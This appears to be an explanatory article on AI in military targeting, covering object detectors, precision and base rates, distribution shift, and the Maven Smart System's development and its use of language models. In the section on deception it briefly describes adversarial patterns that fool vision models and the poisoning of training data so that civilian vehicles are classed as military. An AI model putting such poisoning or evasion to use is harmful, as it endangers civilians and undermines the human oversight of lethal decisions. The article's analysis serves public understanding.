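# AI in military target identification, battle damage assessment and threat warning: uses, errors and human oversight

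## How militaries choose and strike targets, and where AI enters

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, choosing a weapon or other means to attack it, and finding out afterwards what the attack achieved. A target can be a building, a vehicle, a person or a computer network. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021), a possible target matters only to the extent that it enables something the commander needs to stop, so the fact that it exists or belongs to the enemy is not in itself a reason to strike it.

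In targeting, armed forces use artificial intelligence mostly to help people sort information. The software picks out vehicles in drone video, combines reports from many sources, ranks possible targets, drafts plans and estimates damage, while a person keeps the formal decision to use force. The consequences of a software error depend a good deal on the step at which it occurs.

### The targeting cycle

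Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, which each country divides a little differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the US services, has six. In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. This section illustrates them with an imaginary fuel depot behind an enemy front.

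The targeting cycle starts with the commander's objective, such as keeping an armoured brigade from moving for a week. The objective comes with guidance on priorities, how forces must identify targets, and who may approve what.

Analysts then develop targets. They start with a system, such as the enemy's fuel supply, and break it into parts like refineries, pipelines and depots. They assess how much each part matters, how quickly the enemy could repair it and how much fuel the enemy has in reserve. Someone may then nominate a depot as a target. A target nomination is a proposal, not yet approved, to strike a particular object, place or person. The depot gets an electronic folder for imagery, intelligence and legal information. Analysts also use the target database, the authoritative military record of what each known site is and what it is used for.

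Two checks can follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command assess whether the depot matches its description in the folder. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or possible civilian use, reasoning that vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' assessment. Validation checks whether the depot fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how troops may use force). A validator who accepts the folder's description without checking it can therefore approve a wrongly described site.

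A validated target goes onto a target list, with any restrictions it needs. A separate no-strike list covers protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack. The staff compile a prioritised list for a given period from the target lists and mark a cut line, below which they expect to run out of aircraft or munitions.

Next, specialists work out which weapon would do the intended damage to the depot, and how many would be needed. They also estimate the harm to nearby civilians and civilian property. The Joint Chiefs do not allow a formula or casualty number alone to decide whether to strike. Estimates above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The commander then approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list, and units receive their orders.

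During the mission, US forces follow a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They detect the object, establish its identity and exact position, keep it in view, choose how to strike it and get approval, strike, and take a first look at the result. For the depot, most of these steps confirm decisions that people have already made, though they can also lead people to cancel the strike. Fuller assessment comes afterwards. Battle damage assessment is the judgement of what the strike physically damaged and what the enemy can still do. Its findings inform a recommendation on whether to attack again.

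The depot is a planned target, chosen through what doctrine calls deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become important, too late for the plan. The gap between the two can be wide. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a 72-hour timeline in the US system for planning daily air sorties. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a fixed building can emerge as a target too late for the plan, so the US Air Force warns against equating planned with fixed and dynamic with mobile.

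Some late targets are already on a list but were not due for attack that day. Others are unexpected, such as a missile launcher that rolls out of an unknown tunnel. The same general standards of care apply to both, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know less about an unexpected target before they strike it. The approval process can also be much shorter when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon. People therefore tend to have the least time to check a machine's output when they also have the least prior knowledge to check it against.

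### What the software takes in and gives out

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives findings or recommendations to a person who decides. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A person wrote the rule it follows, and the same input always yields the same output. Newer systems instead extract statistical patterns from large sets of examples, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output.

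"AI" now covers tools with little in common, and *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that criticism of one type does not always apply to another. Three types matter most for targeting.

Computer vision software analyzes satellite images, drone video and sometimes radar. It labels an object (as a "launcher", for example), gives its position in the image and assigns a score. With video, it can also follow the object from frame to frame. Staff can use it to develop targets, search for them during a mission, and compare images from before and after a strike. Air Force doctrine separates a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, meaning what it does for the enemy, which people usually have to infer. Because computer vision works from appearance, it may not distinguish a warehouse full of rockets from one full of flour if their roofs look the same.

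Data fusion links records of many kinds that seem to concern the same thing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather, logistics data, social media and military chat among the inputs. The output is a shared, continually updated picture of the battlefield, often with a ranking added. An officer who directs artillery for an army corps might get a list of likely threats in order of priority, with a suggestion of which unit is best placed to hit each one. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported targeting and command software, is a data fusion system, although it also hosts tools of the other types.

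Fusion can also rank people. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that marks someone as a potential target because data on their daily behaviour correlate with data on people already under suspicion. They also point out that a prioritisation tool influences which potential targets its user sees and focuses on. A potential target ranked three-hundredth may get no human attention, even though nobody decided to ignore it.

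Large language models, which take in and produce text, can summarise reports, translate, answer questions and draft alternative plans, known in the military as courses of action. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, says the models could sift intercepted communications in several languages, but that sparse and scattered data in classified settings make this hard. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme to bring AI agents into military workflows, as one of the clearest examples of language models moving into command decisions, where they propose plans and refine them in real time.

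It is less certain how far militaries use such models in actual targeting. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon has not publicly set out its full range of uses. It quotes Anthropic, the developer, as saying that US national security agencies use its models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. This is a supplier's account, and it does not specify what a model contributed to any particular strike. According to press reports cited by RUSI, Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven during the 2026 air campaign against Iran.

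The three types also feed into one another. A vision model's label can become one of many records in a fusion system, and a language model can then write the summary an officer reads. By then, an uncertain detection may look like an established fact unless the system has also passed on the uncertainty.

### Precision, recall, base rate and confidence

Four terms help describe how well such software performs. Precision is the share of a system's flags that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that the system finds. The base rate is the share of real cases among everything the system examines. A false positive is an incorrect flag, such as a civilian lorry labelled as a launcher.

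Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. The software flags 9 of the launchers and 50 ordinary lorries. Its recall is 90 per cent, but only 9 of its 59 flags are right, a precision of about 15 per cent. If the same software made mistakes at the same rates on a military convoy in which half of 1,000 vehicles were launchers, its precision would be about 95 per cent, because the base rate of launchers would be higher. Precision measured in a test is therefore a poor guide to precision on a battlefield where targets are much rarer.

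A confidence score is a number that a model calculates for a single output, for instance 0.9 for "launcher". Troops can treat that score as a nine-in-ten chance of being right only if testers have compared the model's scores with outcomes, under conditions like those in which troops will use the system, and found that they agree.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish it from decision support by where it is used in the targeting cycle and how its errors lead to harm. Autonomous weapons work only in the mission phase, where they carry out a general decision that people made in advance, such as which types of object to attack. Decision support can be used in almost any phase and leaves the particular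 decision to a person. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

The argument that decision support is the less dangerous technology depends entirely on a person approving any use of force before it happens. This safeguard is usually called a human in the loop.

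Some weapons can engage targets with or without an operator's decision, depending on their settings. The Patriot air-defence missile system, which the United States fielded in the 1980s, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator.

Even when a person must approve each strike, approval can become a formality if recommendations arrive quickly and are usually right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to this risk. Blanchard and Bruun use the term "de facto autonomous weapon" for a system whose operator still approves each strike but exercises only nominal oversight. They see this danger in Habsora ("the Gospel"), which Israel has reportedly used to recommend targets in Gaza, because people formally authorise strikes but the workflow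 reportedly keeps the step from recommendation to attack as short as possible.

In a sworn declaration reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, stated that US forces had used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours in Iran. That is about one target every three minutes. This average does not measure the time spent on each target, because many teams work in parallel and staff may have developed and approved much of the list well before the war. The targets still had to be checked at some stage, but the figure does not show when that happened or how thorough it was.

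This is why Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", which implies that the software strengthens human judgement when in some cases it appears to weaken it. Some legislators have also started to consider AI's influence before a person approves a strike. A House bill would require Pentagon guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026).

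### The rules of war in outline

Every strike must satisfy three principles of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. The main treaty setting them out is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but the principles are also customary law, which binds states regardless. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at military objectives, fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan and decide on strikes to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to call off the strike if it becomes clear that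 the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. These duties fall on people, and Blanchard and Bruun stress that nobody can transfer responsibility for them to a machine, but how far a commander may rely on a machine's output in meeting them is disputed.

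## Detecting and classifying objects in sensor data

An object detector is computer vision software that finds and labels things in images. Its output may be the earliest sign that a tank or a launcher is present. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 US Army exercise in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. If the program had misidentified the object, the main chance to notice would have been when the soldiers looked at the image.

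### From labelled images to a box and a score

Developers begin with a list of classes, such as tank, artillery piece and lorry. They collect images, and people draw a box around every example and label it with its class. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Project Maven is the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone footage and later produced the Maven Smart System. Ukraine gives its developers access to 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*.

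The detector is a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network calculates boxes and classes for a labelled image, and a formula converts the difference between its results and the human labels into a penalty. The training program then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After many rounds, most boxes are in the right place and have the right class. Nobody specifies what a launcher looks like, so the network learns to respond to whatever distinguishes launchers from everything else in the training images, which could be the vehicle's shape or the colour of the ground it usually stands on. Training also reproduces labelling mistakes, because if a labeller overlooks a launcher under a net, the network is penalised for finding it.

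Analysts then run the trained network on new images, a step called inference. The network outputs many candidate boxes and, for each box, a score between 0 and 1 for every class. The software drops boxes that score below a set alert threshold and merges boxes that overlap heavily, since they probably surround the same object. The analyst sees the remaining boxes, each with a class and a confidence score.

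A standard detector can only assign classes from a fixed list. If the list has no class for combine harvesters, the detector will either leave a harvester unmarked or label it as the listed vehicle it most resembles. The image may also show very little detail. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a lorry 9 metres long and 2.5 metres wide takes up about 30 pixels by 8.

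Early detectors treated each video frame as a separate picture. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson, interviewed by Hendrix (2026), recalled that when Maven's first algorithms reached US forces in Somalia, the marks on detected objects flickered as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. The shape of the marks also mattered, because a filled blob over a person could hide a weapon on their shoulder, while an empty box left it visible.

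Vision-language models take an image and a written question and produce a written answer, so a user can ask about objects that have no predefined class. But an answer such as "three launchers beside a warehouse" comes without bounding boxes or a confidence score unless developers add them. This makes it harder to check which objects the model counted or to set a threshold below which staff should ignore the answer.

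### What the alert threshold trades away

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more real targets, and lowering it does the reverse. The number of false alarms avoided for each additional target missed depends on how rare the targets are.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. At the chosen threshold its recall is 90 per cent, so it flags 90 launchers and misses 10. Its false-positive rate, the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, is 2 per cent, so it also flags 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Of its 288 flags, 90 are right, which is a precision of 31 per cent. Precision is this low despite the small false-positive rate because other vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to 1.

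The table shows how the same detector might perform at three thresholds. The numbers are invented, though the pattern is typical.

| Alert threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| Low | 97 | 3 | 792 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low finds 7 more launchers but adds 594 false alarms. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to check each flag, the work grows from about two and a half hours to nearly seven and a half. Checking all 10,000 vehicles would take 83 hours. So a detector whose flags are mostly wrong can still save a lot of work, provided that someone checks each flag.

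An analyst can see false alarms on the screen and reject them, but a missed launcher goes unnoticed unless someone searches the same images by eye, another sensor detects it, or it fires. A unit that judges its detector by what appears on the screen will therefore notice poor precision long before poor recall.

No threshold suits every mission. Manson told Hendrix that people in the US military had described a war at sea, where a wrong shot hits water, as quite different from one in a city, where it hits civilians. Manson also said that the United States would probably accept more risk in wartime. Whoever chooses the threshold helps set that level of risk, and that person may be a technician.

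A second, independent check can remove many of the false alarms. If the 288 flags from the example go to another source, such as a radar or an analyst with other intelligence, that also recognises 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of other vehicles, it will keep 81 launchers and about 4 other vehicles. Precision rises from 31 to 95 per cent, while the number of launchers found falls from 90 to 81. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, made the same point. He told Defense One (2025) that to tell combatants from others, "you need to have layers". The improvement depends on the two sources making different mistakes. A second detector trained on the same pictures will tend to mistake the same lorries for launchers, and an analyst who sees only the same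 blurred image may do little better.

A detector searching real imagery examines all the ground in view, including woods, roofs and rubble, and any of it can trigger a false alarm. Testers therefore often count false alarms by area. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, an area of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. Even if the area held 100 real targets and the software found them all, only one detection in eleven would be correct. The review does not give the detection threshold used, or how many of the false detections staff filtered out before an officer saw them.

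### What detectors make possible

Without a detector, even a flawed one, often nobody would look at the data at all. According to an early article on Maven in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, US spy planes and satellites collected more raw data each day than the Defense Department's entire workforce could have analysed in a lifetime. The amount has grown since, with a "near tripling" of the imagery and mapping data that reaches NGA analysts, according to an agency fact sheet cited by Defense One.

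Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that Whitworth credited computer vision with letting analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year. The Ukrainian ministry claims that AI saves analysts up to 90 per cent of their time when spotting signs of the enemy in images and video. Both organisations have an interest in defending their systems, and the ministry's figure is a maximum, so the usual saving may be much smaller. Still, it is hard to see how people alone could watch the more than 100,000 video streams that the ministry says its software processes each month.

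Detectors can also pick out things that people miss. In one case from Manson's book, US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst saw a shepherd who had walked into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, while Maven's software took less than a second on the same video. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, retells another case, from a live raid in Somalia during Maven's early period, in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. These are single incidents, with no count of the times an analyst saw someone the software missed. They do show that people and machines can make different errors, which makes it worth using both.

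### Published accuracy figures

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a correct answer. Testers commonly count a detection as correct when its class matches the human label and its box overlaps the labeller's box enough, for instance when the shared area is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Testers who accept "vehicle" for a tank will get a higher figure than those who require "tank". Press reports may also use "accuracy" to mean recall, precision or something else.

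Early reports of Maven's accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that, a week into combat trials, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Yet Kraus writes that in Somalia, even after operators began to find the software useful, more than half of its detections were wrong. The reports may describe different places and versions of the software, but both could also be true of the same detector. A detector that found 80 of 100 real objects and also raised 100 false alarms would have 80 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision.

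The most widely repeated comparison of Maven with human analysts found that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. In March 2026, Air Force Times attributed these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the figures came from tests, and that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that pioneered Maven's use in targeting.

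These figures describe software from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how accurate Maven is today. Air Force Times gives no result for analysts in the same bad weather, which presumably would have made their job harder too. It also doesn't report how many false alarms the software and the analysts each raised, or how well analysts did with the software's help, which is how the military says it uses Maven.

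Newer statements do not settle how accurate the detectors are. The figures in Manson's book appeared in 2026 but mostly describe earlier years. The NGA, which has run the imagery side of Maven since January 2023, has put forward measures of speed and volume. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), Whitworth said the agency was using AI to sift through millions of detections a day. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency says that the best measure of its year is "how quickly you're running inference", and that the delay had improved by 80 per cent. A faster detector is useful against a moving target, but speed is no evidence that its detections are right. A system that processes more images at the same precision also produces more false alarms.

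### What Ukraine's 70 per cent counts

More recently, the Ukrainian defence ministry said that Avengers, its AI platform for analysing video, identifies 70 per cent of enemy military equipment in real time. The platform works inside DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield management system. The ministry's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* reports that Avengers can detect a single item in 2.2 seconds.

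The 70 per cent figure seems to be recall, but sources describe it differently. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* puts it at 70 per cent of the enemy equipment "shown in video streams". Janes cites a ministry release of 10 August that claims 70 per cent of all targets. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reports "70% accuracy for unique units".

These can be quite different quantities. The count cannot include equipment that no drone filmed, so "all targets" can hardly mean everything the enemy has in the field. Somebody also has to establish how much equipment the video contained, probably by watching it and labelling what they see. A well-hidden gun that neither the labellers nor the software noticed would then not count as a miss. "Unique units" suggests a count by vehicle rather than by frame. If a tank is visible in 300 frames and the software marks it in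 30, a count by vehicle may record a success, while a count by frame records a 10 per cent detection rate.

*What is the kill chain* gives no false-alarm rate or test conditions. In the example with 100 launchers, a detector that found 70 could have raised 20 false alarms (78 per cent precision) or 700 (9 per cent precision). The published figure is consistent with either case and is best read as the ministry's claim about recall on equipment visible in its own video.

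Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told reporters in an interview carried by Air Force Times that "automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets, not more" because the targets are all camouflaged. He thinks the technology works well in large offensives, where forces move in the open. The state website Digital State, by contrast, says that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but it does not give a detection rate.

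Matviyuk and the ministry could both be right. He builds semi-autonomous drones, so he may be describing different software. He also seems to count all targets present, while the ministry counts the equipment shown in video. A detector could find 70 per cent of visible vehicles but less than half of all vehicles present. Matviyuk gives an experienced maker's estimate without test results, but the share of all targets detected is closer to what a commander wants to know.

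### When conditions change

The Ukrainian system is trained mainly on images from DELTA, which come from the war in which it operates, and the ministry updates them regularly. This gives it an advantage that few other systems have, because detectors usually do best on images that resemble their training data. They can get much worse when the terrain, weather, sensor or target changes, a problem engineers call distribution shift.

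In Afghanistan in 2018, Maven's software marked trees as people and rocks as buildings. Later models had success rates of 70 per cent there, but the rate dropped to 30 per cent when US forces tried them in the Philippines, because people stood in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. *Point, click, destroy* also recounts that the algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The programme reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there. According to Manson, spray on a camera lens sometimes made an algorithm lose the ship it was following.

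The clearest account of such a failure comes from a US Air Force test in 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers had trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When the program received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

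The 90 per cent in the headline is the program's confidence in its own answers on the new data, not its accuracy in an earlier test. About 25 per cent of those answers were right. That figure comes from an experiment, not from combat, although Air Force Times writes of "real conditions". Simpson was speaking loosely, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together in the experiment, so his account cannot show which change lowered the accuracy. It is still good evidence that a program's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply.

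A detector can give a wrong answer a high confidence score because the score reflects how strongly the patterns in an image match the ones that training tied to a class. A standard detector has no separate measure of how unfamiliar the image is, so an odd view of a fuel tanker may match "missile" very well. These high-scoring errors also make the alert threshold a less reliable safeguard. If the scores of wrong answers cluster around 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 lets most of them through.

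Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that neither operators nor current systems can reliably spot such failures in real time. That seems too strong for some errors, since an analyst who sees a box labelled "building" around a rock knows something is wrong. The argument is much more convincing for a vehicle a few pixels wide, where the analyst has little more information than the software had.

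The usual remedy is to train the software on more data from the new conditions. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's software was trained largely on images from Afghanistan and was of little use for following refugee movements at the start of the war in Ukraine, so the United States added satellite images of Ukraine to the training set. Collecting new data takes time, and the data may not exist. Developers who wanted to train an algorithm to find submarines discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Pictures of Chinese and Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, so developers also generate artificial images from real ones. The artificial images help only to the extent that they resemble what the sensor will later record.

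### Deception

Enemies deliberately try to fool detection software. The oldest methods, camouflage and decoys, work on software as they do on people. Camouflage lowers recall by hiding real targets, and decoys lower precision by adding false ones.

Machine learning gives attackers further ways to deceive a recognition system. Researchers have shown that a few strips of tape, placed in the right pattern on a stop sign, can lead an image-recognition system to classify it confidently as a speed limit sign, though a person would still see a stop sign. An attacker could in principle paint patterns on a vehicle to cause similar errors, but the road sign demonstration doesn't establish that this would work on a moving vehicle filmed by a drone through haze.

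In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training images or their labels so that the trained detector confuses, for example, a type of civilian vehicle with a military one. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that operators could not detect this in real time because the software would be working as trained. Testers might catch a consistent error before the software is deployed, but only if they use test images that the attacker has not also altered.

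Human review should therefore work well against some tricks, such as a taped sign, and badly against others, such as a good inflatable tank. An enemy also does not need to understand the software to fool the detector. If crews notice that vehicles under a certain kind of net tend to survive, they will put more vehicles under such nets, and the detector's recall in the field will fall while its test results stay the same.

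## Building and ranking target lists

A detector labels objects in images. Before a force can strike one of these objects, its staff have to establish where it is, whether other sources support the label, how much the object matters and which unit could hit it. US forces do much of this work in the Maven Smart System.

### From a detection to a commander's screen

Suppose a drone films a vehicle at the edge of a wood and a detector flags it as a launcher. Maven adds map coordinates to the flag and shows it with its other data about the area. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says Maven has more than 179 data feeds. If Maven also holds a radio intercept from a missile unit in the same wood, the intercept and the flag may be linked as evidence about one object. Two sources then seem to support the identification, but the link is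 a guess, because the radio may have been in another vehicle.

A fixed site, such as the fuel depot from the first section, usually already has an entry in the target database. Staff can view that entry on the same map as that morning's detections, where the two can look equally current even if nobody has updated the entry for ten years.

Staff then nominate the vehicle or the depot as a target. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven already builds and shares target folders for Army artillery and helps staff compile a prioritised list. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that users can call up targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. Sensors cannot measure strategic importance, so somebody has to decide, for example, that launchers matter more than fuel depots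 this week. The ranking tool then applies that decision to every entry, including the wrongly labelled ones.

The next step matches the target to a unit and a weapon. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action, which cover the direction of attack and the munitions. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls the matching tool the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. For aircraft, however, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are "unlikely to reliably perform" weaponeering, the choice of weapon for a wanted effect, and would leave it to experienced planners. They see software as ideal for later assigning aircraft and weapons across hundreds of missions, which resembles the scheduling parcel companies do daily.

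An officer checking a recommendation can quickly confirm that a battery is in range and has rockets left. It is much harder to confirm that a particular bomb will destroy a basement and leave the flats next door standing.

The commander then sees a map, a list and a set of options, and can choose a strike package by clicking on the screen. Several headquarters led by three- and four-star officers already brief from Maven instead of making slides. Once a person approves an artillery strike, Maven sends the target's details and the firing order to the artillery's command system. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes an old source of error but also a chance for someone to notice that they are wrong.

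### How the programme grew

Project Maven started in April 2017 under Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer. Manson told Hendrix that poor record-keeping had infuriated Cukor in earlier wars, when he could not regularly get basic information about roadside bombs. Cukor wanted to go around the intelligence organisations and deliver AI straight to the people running operations. That gets information to them sooner, but it also bypasses the staff whose job is to question sources.

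Google, Maven's first contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The 18th Airborne Corps first experimented with the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, an earlier study from the Georgetown centre where Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco work, describes how the corps developed the system with technology companies in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. By 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. The corps' commander, General Michael Kurilla, later took over Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, and used elements of Maven there, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

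After that the system spread fast. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract worth $480 million, and the ceiling has since risen to almost $1.3 billion. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. That spring Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a directive making it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among Maven's newer uses beyond targeting.

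The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. The office absorbed the Maven programmes when the Pentagon formed it in late 2021, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*, and since August 2025 it has reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office still supports Maven and that existing programmes continue without interruption. The new name follows a presidential order on terminology and does not indicate a new kind of software.

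### What language models added

Palantir builds a platform that runs other companies' AI models. It does not make its own, as its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, points out in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). In late 2024, Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven. Klare writes that commanders could then use the combined system to generate and rank target lists by different criteria and, after a strike, review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

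MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries a similar account, given to the BBC by people familiar with the system. Analysts organise satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then feed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A language model can therefore affect both which sites reach the list and what a senior officer reads about them.

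The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude in Maven, after a dispute over limits on its use, but accounts conflict on when. Michael said on 10 September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 11 October Sankar said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced them with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia supply the current models, according to Belfiore (2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles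 d'Anthropic*).

Sankar sells the platform and Michael oversaw the change, so neither is a neutral judge of its effects. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Neither remark is a measure of accuracy. When a model is replaced, staff who have learned where it tends to go wrong have to learn this again for the new one, and tests of the old model do not cover its replacement.

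### What the speed figures count

Officials, researchers and journalists have published several striking figures about Maven. They measure different things.

| Claim | What it counts | Earliest source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people do the work of 2,000 | Staff on a targeting team in 2022, compared with the Iraq war in 2003 | CSET, 2024 |
| 1,000 an hour | Tactical decisions, as a goal | CSET, 2024 |
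| 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 | Targets the software could process before and after it gained language models | Manson, 2026 |
| One person and four hours instead of 50 people and two weeks | Work needed to plan 1,000 strikes | Sankar, 2026 |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran on the first day | Central Command, 2026 |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck in Iran with the use of AI | Stanley's sworn declaration, 2026 |

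The staffing figure comes from the corps that helped develop the system. It spans 19 years, during which sensors and networks changed as well as targeting software, so it cannot show how much of the reduction in staff is due to AI. The team of 20 presumably also leaves out the engineers who maintain the software and the people who label its training images.

The figure of 1,000 an hour should not count as a measurement. In 2024 CSET described helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour as the "ultimate goal" for Maven and the soldiers using it. Army Times quoted this correctly, but under a headline about probing 1,000 targets. Sandboxx later wrote that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which presents the goal as an existing capability and replaces decisions with target nominations.

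Manson's figures come from her own reporting. "Process" could mean anything from loading a record to completing a target folder, so the fivefold increase shows that more targets passed through the system, but not how much work went into each.

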